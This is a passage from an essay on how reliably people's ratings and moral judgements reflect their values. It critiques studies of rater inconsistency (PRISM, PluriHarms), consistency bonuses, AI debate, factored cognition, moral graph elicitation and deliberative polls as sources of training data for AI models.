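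Unreliable ratings are unlikely to be the main reason the prediction failed. Students who accepted a sacrifice in one hypothetical dilemma tended to accept it in the others, and the combined score had a reliability of 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. That figure measures consistency within one sitting, so their views could have changed before the laboratory visit, but the amount that views typically change in a week would weaken a strong link between answers and behavior without removing it. The sample was also large enough to give a good chance of detecting a fairly small effect. So the students' consistent answers to hypothetical questions seem to have revealed little about how they behaved.

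But the study did not ask people about imaginary mice and then show the same people real ones. Its predictions came from dilemmas about killing people, and someone might refuse to kill one person to save five but be willing to shock one mouse to spare five. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford note this change from human victims to mice, and add that earlier experiments, including their own, had already compared real and hypothetical versions of such problems. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2019) replied that their conclusion rests on three findings together, including the difference between responses to real and imagined mice.

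That comparison has weaknesses too. Both groups came from the same pool of students, but the researchers filled the real condition first and gave the written version to the rest. Those students read about the mice straight after ten dilemmas about killing people, which could have affected their answers, while the other group had a break of at least a week between the two. The students facing the cages also had only 20 seconds to act, with an experimenter standing in the background. The difference between the groups may therefore reflect time pressure or the experimenter's presence as well as whether the mice were real.

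Even a perfect comparison between hypothetical answers and real choices would not settle which a developer should want. Bostyn et al. describe an experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues in which people were more willing to hurt others for money when the money and the harm were real than when both were imaginary. Few of them would want an AI system to copy what they did. Their hypothetical answers may be better evidence of their values than their conduct, which may reflect temptation.

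The mouse experiment is less clear because the students had nothing to gain. Those who pressed the button may have discovered that they cared more about five suffering animals than about avoiding doing harm themselves, or they may have acted in a hurry and regretted it. The experimenters asked the students afterwards to explain their decision. They could also show the students their hypothetical answers a month later and ask whether they would press the button again, which would help show whether they stand by those answers or by what they did.

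## Inconsistency in the ratings used to train AI models

Developers who train language models on people's ratings of text rarely ask anyone to rate the same text twice. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the most widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items needed to measure how often raters contradict themselves. They found two public datasets that come close to including such items.

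For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on topics the participants chose. Participants saw up to four models' answers to their opening message and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers to every later message.

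In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. They aimed to draw 84% of the requests from the middle of the range, where people tend to disagree.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

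### What the two percentages count

In 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the two answers were not identical, so the rater may have had a good reason to prefer one of them.

The PRISM percentage is also uncertain. An appendix to the paper reports 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent, without explaining the difference. This larger set is probably the source of another prominent claim, that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. But participants had only about six conversations each, so they can't have typed nearly identical messages tens of thousands of times. Most of the 43,933 pairs are probably different answers to a single message. Someone who scores two different answers 15 points apart is expressing a preference, as the researchers asked, rather than being inconsistent.

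The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of requests, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the seven asked for the same thing in different words. In the other four, they thought one request was clearly worse, for example because it asked for more graphic detail about cruelty to an animal. In a closer analysis of these four in the appendix, they counted raters as consistent if they scored the worse request more than 15 points higher. About 106 of the 240 ratings labelled "inconsistent" in the other analysis meet this standard for consistency. The closer analysis found strong inconsistency in 11.6% of cases.

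### The same answer with two scores

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which one person had scored exactly the same answer, from the same model and to the same message, more than once. The gaps between their scores ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. The researchers sorted the cases by what they thought had caused the gap.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
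| Non-attitude: nothing in the answer to have a preference about | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: several reasonable ways to judge the answer | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater seems to have misread the answer or the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the question, scored 47 and 1 |
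| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political opinion, scored 63 and 85 |

The 44 cases include only gaps of 15 points or more, so we can't use them to estimate how often people score an identical answer differently. Kirk and colleagues had looked at a different set, also of 44 cases, in which a rater received the same answer word for word two or three times, usually from closely related models. They included every such case, whatever the scores. The median gap was one point and the average was 5.8. This is probably close to a best case for consistency, since nearly all of these raters could see the identical answers together and match the scores.

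Some of the cases in the table's set may also come from a single screen, although the paper describes them as ratings on separate occasions. In one, the user thanks the model for its advice, and the reply mentions tips on investing. The model probably produced this reply twice when PRISM collected two answers from it, and the rater scored them 100 and 50 side by side. One person is unlikely to have had the same exchange twice, word for word. Those scores would be odd, but they wouldn't show that the rater's opinion had changed over time. Four of the nine published PRISM examples also include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale, so some raters may have left a slider where it was.

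Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that sorting the inconsistencies is a matter of judgement. They report that every inconsistency about a greeting was a non-attitude, but they had classified those cases that way partly because they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about a greeting. A rater might well enjoy a cheerful greeting in the first conversation and find it tiresome by the sixth.

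Erratic scores for identical answers do less harm if a developer trains on comparisons rather than raw scores. A reward model gives identical texts identical scores, so it learns nothing from a pair of identical answers, whichever one the rater preferred. The inconsistency still becomes a problem if the developer compares one of those answers with a different answer.

### Two ways of asking about a reactor

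The three pairs of equivalent requests in PluriHarms are a better test of how wording affects ratings. In one pair, both requests are for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The first is about overriding boron controls and ignoring alarms, and the second is about manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored the first 100 and the second 0.

| Subject of both requests | Average scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
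|---|---|---|
| Defeating a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

Nobody rated the same wording twice, so we don't know how many of these raters would have changed their score anyway. The two averages for the app are almost equal, which means raters moved in both directions, as they would if the changes were noise. For the reactor, the second wording lowered the average of 91 people's ratings by 15 points. Part of that drop may be reasonable, because the first request mentions a rapid increase in reactivity, while the second asks for maximum power, which could sound like ordinary engineering.

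Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, who rated two pairs of equivalent requests. The difference in ratings was statistically significant for only one pair.

### The 18.6% of verdicts that flip

The paper's best-known claim is that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. This uses a different meaning of "inconsistent", because PluriHarms raters saw each request only once. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

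inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected from a random set of their scores.

A low ratio means the rater gave similar scores to requests on the same theme. But PluriHarms deliberately includes milder and more serious requests, so similar scores aren't always a sign of a reliable rater. Suppose five privacy requests range from a question about choosing a password to a plan for stealing medical records. A rater who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 has a high variance, while one who scores them all 70 has none. A filter based on this ratio would tend to remove the first rater, who seems to be reading more carefully.

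Ghafouri and colleagues split raters at the median ratio and repeatedly drew panels of five. A panel's verdict was "harmful" if most of its members gave scores above 50. Panels of low-ratio raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and panels of high-ratio raters did so on 11. The published figure of 18.6% seems to combine the two counts, which add up to 28 requests, or 18.7%. If so, removing the inconsistent raters, which leaves the low-ratio group, would change about one verdict in nine rather than nearly one in five.

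Even one in nine is hard to interpret without comparing it to results from panels drawn from a random half of the raters. If 55% of people consider a request harmful, the majority of a random panel of five will agree with them 59% of the time, and two such panels will disagree almost half the time. PluriHarms includes many requests like this by design.

Filtering would raise the average score by only about 6.6 points, not the 13.2 that Ghafouri and colleagues report. Their figure is the difference between the low-ratio and high-ratio halves, and dropping one half would move the overall average by about half that difference. They did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say whether doing so would help is an open question.

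### Whether noise or inattention explains it

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that collecting more ratings would not cancel out the inconsistency, because it skews the ratings in one direction, with high-ratio raters also judging requests to be less harmful. A more elaborate noise model would not be enough either, they add, since a developer should discard a rater's answer if it has no opinion behind it but might keep one that depends on the wording.

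The evidence for a direction is weak because it rests on the same ratio. Scores near the top of the scale have less room to vary, so people who find most requests in a theme very harmful may look consistent for that reason alone. The ratio also varied much more between themes than between people, which suggests it depends largely on the requests.

The reply is more convincing for wording, because most raters share the 15-point shift and hiring more of them would not remove it. Similar evidence suggests that how developers present an answer also affects its score. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a new group who read PRISM answers gave them about the same scores as the original raters, but people who heard the answers scored them about seven points higher.

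Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently, which suggests that inattention doesn't explain all of them. The Goldman Sachs pair allows a rough estimate of carelessness. Suppose careful raters score both requests about 6, and careless raters do the same for one request but click at random on the scale for the other. A careless rater's two scores will then differ by more than 30 about 64% of the time. Only 5% of raters had a gap that large, so perhaps 8% clicked at random. The same rate of random clicking on the reactor pair would account for only about 4 of its 24 percentage points.

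Pure random clicking is therefore an unlikely explanation. But people may read a short question about bankers carefully and skim a technical one about boron, and the rate of random clicking on an easy question can't show how often they skim technical ones.

### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest of people comparing AI outputs. The researchers gave 87 participants pairs of answers to questions from the participants' own ChatGPT histories. A model had written one answer using facts about the person and the other without them. Participants said which answer they would rather receive, and whether it was "much" or "slightly" better. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

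| First answer | Preferred the same answer again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If people were equally inconsistent on every pair, 68% agreement would mean that they make their usual choice about 80% of the time, by the formula used earlier. Unfamiliar topics and trivial differences can't easily explain the changes, because these people were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially.

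The slight preferences are probably more consistent than random answers would be. Participants could say that the answers were about the same, and they did so in 18% of the judgements the researchers kept. If a tie in the second session counted as a change, as the researchers' definition implies, someone who answered at random with that share of ties would repeat their first preference only 41% of the time.

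However, the sample is very small. Even if strong and slight preferences were equally stable, a gap of 15 points would appear by chance about one time in six. That calculation treats the 75 comparisons as independent, but they come from ten people, so the real uncertainty is greater.

### Paying, weighting and filtering raters

The researchers dropped the slight preferences and ties in response to the retest. This left 291 strong preferences out of the 673 in which the person had favoured one answer. They trained and tested their reward model on these 291, and it predicted 72.8% of them correctly.

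Training only on strong preferences makes the data cleaner but can change what it shows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people compare 100 pairs of personalised and general answers. They strongly prefer the personalised answer in 30 pairs and the general one in 10, and slightly prefer the personalised answer in 10 and the general one in 50. People favour the general answer in 60% of all pairs, but a model trained only on the strong preferences would learn that they favour the personalised one 75% of the time.

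Other methods judge the rater instead of the answer. Liu and colleagues propose checking whether raters agree with themselves and basing bonuses on the result. Companies usually have experts check raters' work, but a careful rater can still disagree with an expert about which answer is better. Comparing raters with themselves avoids mistaking such disagreement for carelessness.

Liu and colleagues also work out how the size of the bonus should depend on the checks. They compare each payment scheme with an ideal one in which the company observes quality directly. If pay rises steadily with measured quality, the company's loss relative to the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of checked answers. With a single bonus for passing a threshold, the loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*). Checking four times as many answers would cut the first loss to a quarter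 and the second to a little under half.

Checking raters against themselves can penalise careful people who get close questions. In Liu and colleagues' model of raters who sometimes toss a coin, let η be the chance that a rater treats an item carefully and *p* the chance that a careful rater picks the first answer. If the same probabilities apply when the item comes up again, the chance of matching answers is

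agreement = ½ + 2η²(*p* − ½)².

A bonus for self-agreement can pay a careless rater more than a careful one. A careful rater who sees close pairs, and has a 60% chance of choosing a particular answer in each, will agree with themselves 52% of the time when shown the same pairs twice. Self-agreement rises to 60% for a rater who tosses a coin for half of their ratings, at random, but sees easy pairs where they otherwise choose one answer 95% of the time.

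A fairer scheme would compare raters only on pairs of answers that are about equally close in quality. *Same Words, Different Judgments* found that people agreed more with each other when an AI system had scored the two answers far apart. A developer could use the AI scores as a rough guide to closeness, although agreement between raters isn't the same as a rater's agreement with their own earlier choices. People can also differ on how close a pair is.

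Bonuses for consistency might also lead people to rate by a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer answer, because that is the easiest way to be consistent. People who judged ideograms by symmetry alone were more consistent than those who considered five features, and a bonus would likewise reward raters for considering fewer features.

*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses self-agreement to weight people's answers in a test of AI models, rather than in training. Ten people looked at 1,800 scenes and chose which of five actions they would like a robot to take. They could select several actions if they liked them equally, and chose 2.24 on average. They saw 20 of the scenes twice without being told. A model's overall score gave more weight to predicting the choices of people who were more consistent. Someone with three near-equal favourites may tick a different two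 each time, and would then count for less than someone with one clear favourite.

Twenty repeats also measure a person's consistency only roughly. If each repeat is scored as a match or not, someone whose true rate of agreement is 75% could easily have a measured rate anywhere from 55% to 95%. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. This would add about 5% to 10% to the cost of collecting ratings. That many repeats should be enough to catch someone who answers at random, but not to rank the other raters precisely.

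Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to ratings of items on which many people contradict themselves, and letting raters say they are unsure. An "unsure" option seems especially useful because it lets careful raters report that a question is close instead of having to guess.

### Do ratings that need more reasoning vary more?

Ratings can be erratic even when there is almost nothing to work out. Of the 44 inconsistent PRISM cases, 18 were greetings, thanks or similar remarks, and another eight were factual questions. People can judge a greeting at a glance, so greetings would be expected to be among the most stable items if reasoning were the main source of instability.

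This doesn't mean that people rate greetings more erratically than other answers, because an answer could enter the set only if a model produced exactly the same words more than once. Models do that mostly with greetings and other stock phrases, and almost never with something like an analysis of tax policy. To compare greetings with other answers, we would need to know how many greetings people scored consistently, which the paper doesn't report.

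The PluriHarms pairs suggest the opposite, because ratings of the two technical pairs were far less stable than ratings of the question about Goldman Sachs executives. But almost all the raters agreed that asking where bankers studied is harmless, so their scores were bunched at the bottom of the scale. Ratings of the technical requests may have been less stable because the requests took more thought, were closer to the borderline or covered a subject the raters knew less about.

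Neither dataset is suited to testing long chains of reasoning. PRISM told its models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, and most requests in PluriHarms were a sentence or two long. For a better test, researchers could ask people to compare pairs of short answers and pairs of long reports, then repeat the comparisons a few days later. They could match the two kinds of pairs by how strongly people said they preferred one option, so that weaker preferences wouldn't explain any difference. If reasoning makes ratings less stable, people should change their minds more often about the reports.

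### Mistaken beliefs about an output

When outputs are long and technical, raters may also misunderstand what they are rating. The person who gave the reactor requests scores of 100 and 0 might have had stable values. If they recognised the danger in "ignoring alarms" but thought that manipulating boron levels was routine maintenance, they would have applied the same standard both times. Ghafouri and colleagues classify this case as a constructed preference, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the rater constructed a preference or misunderstood a request.

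Researchers could distinguish mistaken beliefs, unstable values and sensitivity to wording by having raters score each wording several times, both before and after an explanation of the technical terms. Raters with a fixed but mistaken belief would score each wording consistently until they heard the explanation, and would then score both wordings alike. Raters with unstable values would give the same wording different scores both before and after the explanation. Raters swayed by the wording itself would still score the two wordings differently after they understood that the requests were equivalent.

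Retests alone are misleading when raters have to find errors. Suppose a rater compares a sound report with a more polished one that contains a serious mistake. The rater chooses the sound report only if they spot the mistake, and they have the same chance of spotting it each time.

| Chance of spotting the mistake | Chooses the sound report | Same choice on a retest |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
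| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 82% |

A rater who misses nine mistakes in ten is exactly as consistent as one who catches nine in ten. A bonus for consistency would pay both equally, but a reward model trained on the first rater's choices would learn to prefer polished reports with mistakes in them. As outputs become harder to check, raters' agreement with their own earlier judgments would first fall and then rise again, because they would eventually fail in the same way every time.

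A developer could plant known mistakes in some outputs and record how often raters find them. Showing raters the mistakes they missed and letting them choose again would help distinguish failure to notice mistakes from a preference for presentation over accuracy. A rater who switches from the polished report to the sound one already cared about accuracy but needed help with checking. A rater who sees the mistake, keeps the polished report and makes the same choice a week later may value presentation more, and a model of that person's preferences should record that.

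## Trials of methods that guide people through long questions

One simple way to guide raters through a long report is to show them the mistakes they missed. Other methods have people write down reasons, answer objections, judge one piece of a question at a time, or talk to a chatbot or to each other before they decide. Researchers have judged these methods by measures ranging from accuracy to how well represented people felt. To show that a method makes answers about values dependable, researchers would have to question the same people again later, compare them with people who had no guidance, and check that the guidance had not supplied the answer.

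### Writing reasons and hearing objections

Crowdsourcing researchers used written justifications well before people were asked to rate chatbot answers. In MicroTalk, a system by Drapeau and colleagues, a worker answered a question, wrote a justification, read counterarguments by other workers, and could then change the answer. *Cicero* (2018) let workers respond to each other's points over several turns. On a task of identifying relationships stated in a text, this discussion raised individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the earlier method. On a word game with many possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

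These questions had right answers, so workers became more accurate when they gave in to a better argument. When two raters disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is too blunt, one may give in only because the other is more forceful. Both would then record the same preference, and the data would look more reliable despite having lost a real opinion.

Writing down reasons worked less well in a trial on political opinions. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,173 Americans. Each read a neutral summary of one policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, and rated their support for it on a seven-point scale. For the next seven minutes, one randomly chosen group wrote about their view, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. A second group discussed the same points with a chatbot, and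 a third watched an unrelated video. Everyone rated the policy again, discussed it in groups of three, and rated it once more.

Among people who watched the video, 17.4% changed their rating, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote. The video group's figure gives an idea of how much opinions change in a few minutes when nothing relevant has happened. Writing also left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did. We would expect this if people reasoning alone mostly find support for what they already think, but the evidence is weak, because this was one of 18 exploratory comparisons and only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The session took about half an hour and had no later follow-up, so we can't tell whether writing made anyone's opinion last longer.

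An AI debate gives people the objections from both sides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, each defending one statement, and people chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single AI adviser defended one of the statements, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. When groups of judges discussed a debate after reading it, the discussion did not improve their accuracy further.

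Judging from the percentages, only about 90 people judged debates alone and 80 had an adviser, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be chance. The adviser result is also hard to interpret because advisers defended both true and false statements. If half of them defended each, an adviser who persuaded everyone would leave accuracy at 50%, and so might one who persuaded nobody. The experiment suggests that hearing both sides can help people correct the factual steps in a long answer. It has little bearing on whether people's values are stable, and on a moral question no accuracy score would show that a debater had misled them.

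### Judging an argument one step at a time

*Factored cognition* is the idea of answering a hard question by splitting it into parts small enough for someone to judge without seeing the rest. Ought (2020), a research organisation that hoped to use the idea in AI alignment, tested it on Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes. A second expert added quotes to rebut them. At least four judges rated each step without seeing the review or the other steps, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

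Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When the experts split their arguments into about four steps each, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. But Ought had chosen the passing mark after seeing the ratings. With a different mark, the method accepted half the true claims, but 40% of the claims it accepted were false. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the results depended heavily on how Ought combined their ratings.

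A method that requires every step to pass will predictably reject many true claims. If judges approve a sound step 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a sound argument with four steps will pass only 41% of the time.

Other errors came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review and no short quote conveyed it. Judges also missed gaps in arguments, such as subclaims that sounded relevant but didn't support the main claim.

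Ought suggested using longer arguments, simpler steps and rebuttals in the expert's own words, but it had not tried these when it published. It also couldn't say whether splitting arguments into subclaims worked better than giving judges just the main claim with quotes.

Some judges saw only the claim, which provided an unguided comparison. But nobody judged the same step again later, and the experts could steer the judges by choosing which quotes to show them. Moral questions add a further difficulty because a person can accept every part of an argument and still reject the conclusion.

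### Splitting the kidney choice into parts

Take the two kidney patients described at the start. Instead of asking who should get the kidney, a developer could ask someone how much each difference between the patients is worth, using years of life gained from the transplant as a common unit. Suppose they give these invented answers:

| Difference | Favours | Worth in years of life |
|---|---|---|
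| Five more years of life | A | 5 |
| One more dependent | A | 3 |
| Normal weight | A | 1 |
| Two more years of waiting | B | 4 |
| Twenty more working hours a week | B | 3 |

Patient A wins by nine to seven. If the person had simply chosen A, the learner would have only that choice to learn from. The parts give it four exchange rates that can be applied to other patients. They also show that B would win if the person valued the difference in waiting time at more than six years of life, and they can be checked for mistakes. For example, the person may have counted weight because they think heavier patients die sooner after a transplant, but the years of life already account for that. Removing weight would cut A's lead from two to one.

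Even when the question is split, the total can vary enough between occasions to change which option comes out ahead. Suppose each of the four exchange rates varies independently between occasions, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. A's lead then has a standard deviation of three years, and B will come out ahead on about 25% of occasions. If the developer asked for each rate on four occasions and averaged the answers, that share would fall to 9%.

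An anchor could also shift all the rates at once. If a large number at the top of the page led the person to double all four, the five extra years of life would still count as five, because years of life are the unit of measurement. B would then win by 14 to 13, no matter how often the developer asked.

If the person sees the original total and still says the kidney should go to B, they may have misjudged one of the rates, or the differences may not simply add up. For example, someone might think urgent need can outweigh a place in the queue but several small advantages together can't. The learner could fit the verdict by raising the value of the waiting time from four years to seven or lowering the value of the dependent from three to zero, but these changes would give quite different predictions for other patients.

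If the learner ignores the person's overall verdict and adds up their answers about the parts, it overrules them with a rule for adding that they may never have accepted. Keeping only the verdict discards most of what the learner gained by asking about the parts. It would be better to record both, ask the person which part they would change, and test the revised rates on a new pair of patients before relying on them.

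### Interviews about what matters

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) relies more on a conversation to split up the question. In its method, *moral graph elicitation*, a person picks a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asks what the person would pay attention to when answering her. If they reply with a slogan, the chatbot might ask what good thing the slogan protects, or ask for a story about a time they lived by the value behind it. The chatbot then writes a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to, and the person edits the card until they are satisfied.

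Next, GPT-4 writes short stories in which someone moves from living by one participant's value to living by another's. Other participants say whether the character became wiser. If most agree, the *moral graph* gets an arrow from the first value to the second. An algorithm originally used to rank web pages then finds the leading values. If some people judge value B wiser than A, and others judge C wiser than B, the votes for B also raise C's ranking.

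The graph therefore links judgements into a chain that no participant has to work through, but this assumes that the judgements are transitive. Someone could think that A improves on B and that D improves on A without thinking that D improves on B. Klingefjord and colleagues say that the assumption seems to hold for at least one step but needs more research.

Five hundred Americans tried the method, typically taking 15 minutes, and the resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 97% produced a card, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. Participants were more positive about the process than two comparison groups who had used pol.is, a website where people vote on each other's statements.

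These all measure how people felt about the process. In the Swedish experiments on choice blindness, people accepted and defended answers they had never given, so recognising a card as one's own is weak evidence that the person held that value before the interview. The trial had no retest and no group who wrote down their values without help. Interviewing the same people again a month later, without showing them their old cards, would show whether they arrived at similar ones.

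Participants were also about as likely to endorse cards from other requests (38.3%) as cards from the request they had chosen (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values generalise to new situations, but the result could also occur if the cards were agreeable enough to suit almost any situation.

The interview can steer people by changing the subject. A participant who starts with "Abortion is murder" might end up with a card about helping the girl find people with more life experience. They may sincerely endorse that card and still believe what they said first. An AI system trained on the card might then give advice they would reject, much as the person in the kidney example rejected the total.

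The stories might also sway participants, as the researchers acknowledge. They wrote their prompts to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They found only one small loop in the graph, where following the arrows leads back to the starting value, and regard the graph as coherent. But if GPT-4 told the story of each pair of values in only one direction, loops would be rare whatever people believed. Researchers could check this by showing half the participants the story in reverse, with an equally good argument for the opposite change. If most people in both halves saw a gain in wisdom, the arrows would reflect the stories rather than people's values.

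### A conversation before fitting a reward model

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used conversation to build a separate reward model for each person. Their system sorts examples of an AI agent's behaviour into groups and shows the person a typical example from each. The person says, for example, whether the agent is behaving respectfully and why. A language model then guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others they might consider. If this changes the person's idea of respect, they go through the examples again.

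The system then asks about the new example it finds hardest to judge. It measures this by

uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|,

which is 1 when the two probabilities are equal and 0.2 when they are 90% and 10%. Finally, the language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to judge new behaviour. The developer doesn't have to turn the person's reasons into a formula, so the model can in principle handle exceptions and conditions that a weighted sum would miss.

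In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent was respectful while gathering apples among other agents' orchards. After a reflective conversation with each person, the system predicted their later judgements with 68% accuracy, counting both kinds of judgement equally. A version that collected examples and explanations but skipped the conversation reached 59%. In another study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas, and accuracy was 65% with the conversation and 53% without it. The second result is borderline because the group was small. A simple neural network trained on 30 of a person's own answers predicted the car decisions better than the system did, with 79% accuracy.

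Both versions of the system predicted labels that people gave after the conversation. In interviews, participants said that their idea of respect had developed during the exercise, and Blair and colleagues report that the system's suggestions "actively shaped" it. They name five of the 21 participants who revised their ideas after seeing the suggested alternatives. If the system led someone to think that picking up garbage was respectful, that person would label later examples accordingly. The model that had read the conversation would have a record of this change, which the comparison model would lack.

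So the improvement may come partly from the system predicting its own influence on people's labels. The studies can't separate this influence from a better understanding of what people already thought, because everyone had the conversation before labelling and nobody labelled the examples again later. Researchers could test this by having people label one set of examples before the conversation, another straight after it, and a third a month later. If the conversation revealed values that people already held, it should help the system predict the labels in all three sets. If it helped only with the second set, the improvement would come from a temporary effect of the conversation.

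### Deliberative polls

A *deliberative poll* gives people much longer to think. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, send them briefing materials, bring them together to discuss the issues and question experts, and then survey them again. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues in a poll called America in One Room. The organisers also surveyed a control group who did not attend.

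*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, by James Fishkin and colleagues, found that participants still differed from the control group about a year later, in both their voting intentions and their actual votes. The paper attributes this to increased political engagement. Stanford CDDRL's research summary, *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, also reports effects on turnout and links them to people following politics more closely.

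Someone might follow the news and vote because of that weekend and still abandon every view they formed there. A later America in One Room poll, on democratic reform, gives more direct evidence on whether opinions last. Support for letting citizens register to vote online rose from 45% to 56%. Among Republicans, it rose from 30% to 48% over the weekend but had fallen to 38% three months later, so a little under half of the gain remained.

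These percentages describe whole groups and could hide much more switching by individuals. The lasting eight-point gain among Republicans could come from 8% of them changing their minds for good, or from 25% moving one way and 17% moving the other. To model individuals, a developer would need to know what share of people gave the same answer at the end of the weekend and three months later. If deliberation makes opinions steadier, that share should be higher than in a control group questioned over the same three months. The organisers survey the same people each time, so they may already have the data to calculate it.

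Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* describes two follow-up surveys of more than 400 young people who deliberated in July 2024. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* uses a larger experiment, with a follow-up a year later, to test whether people's considered judgements influence how they vote. Comparing judgements with votes comes closer to testing validity than another survey would, although people also vote for reasons that have little to do with any one policy.

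The organisers of a deliberative poll can steer it by choosing the briefing materials, experts and moderators. A control group that receives none of these can't show which of them changed people's minds. Li and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries by Goodin and Niemeyer, in which attitudes shifted more while jurors were gathering information and reflecting alone than during formal discussion. If that is typical, whoever writes the briefing may have more influence than anyone in the discussion. Giving one group the briefing without the discussion would help to measure the briefing's effect.

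### Checking whether the guide supplied the answer

Li and colleagues instructed the chatbot in their trial to stay neutral and not to press people to change their minds, but 30.1% of its users changed their rating of the policy during the conversation, compared with 17.4% of people who watched a video. Chatbot users were about twice as likely to move between supporting, opposing and neutral (13.8% compared with 6.4%). A guide can evidently change people's answers without arguing for anything, and Armstrong hoped to limit this kind of influence by keeping questions short. Even the economists who let people correct their own choices decided which conflicts to point out.

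Li and colleagues doubt that their chatbot steered people overall. By the end of the group discussion, average ratings in all three conditions had moved by similar amounts, between 0.73 and 0.79 points, and in the same general direction. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot made changes happen earlier that the discussion would have caused anyway.

This is good evidence that the chatbot didn't push people strongly towards one side. But it could have nudged people in different directions, depending on what they told it, without changing the averages. Participants also gave their final ratings after talking with two other people, which may have hidden some of the chatbot's effect. The trial's main finding, that the chatbot led to better discussions, doesn't rule out such an effect, because a thoughtful discussion can still start from opinions that the chatbot had shaped. The same AI model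 that ran the chatbot also scored the discussions, although people checked a sample of 108 messages.

Researchers could measure a guide's influence by giving people different guides that follow the same instructions. The guides could be two models from different companies and a trained human interviewer, in case the models share a bias. People would work through the same long question twice, a month apart. Some would have the same guide both times, some would switch guides, and others would have no guide either time.

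Suppose 80% of people give the same answer again with the same guide, 70% do with no guide, and 65% do after switching guides. The low rate after switching suggests that the guide was steering people to the same answer both times. A developer who had tested only the first two groups would conclude that the guide had made people's preferences more stable.
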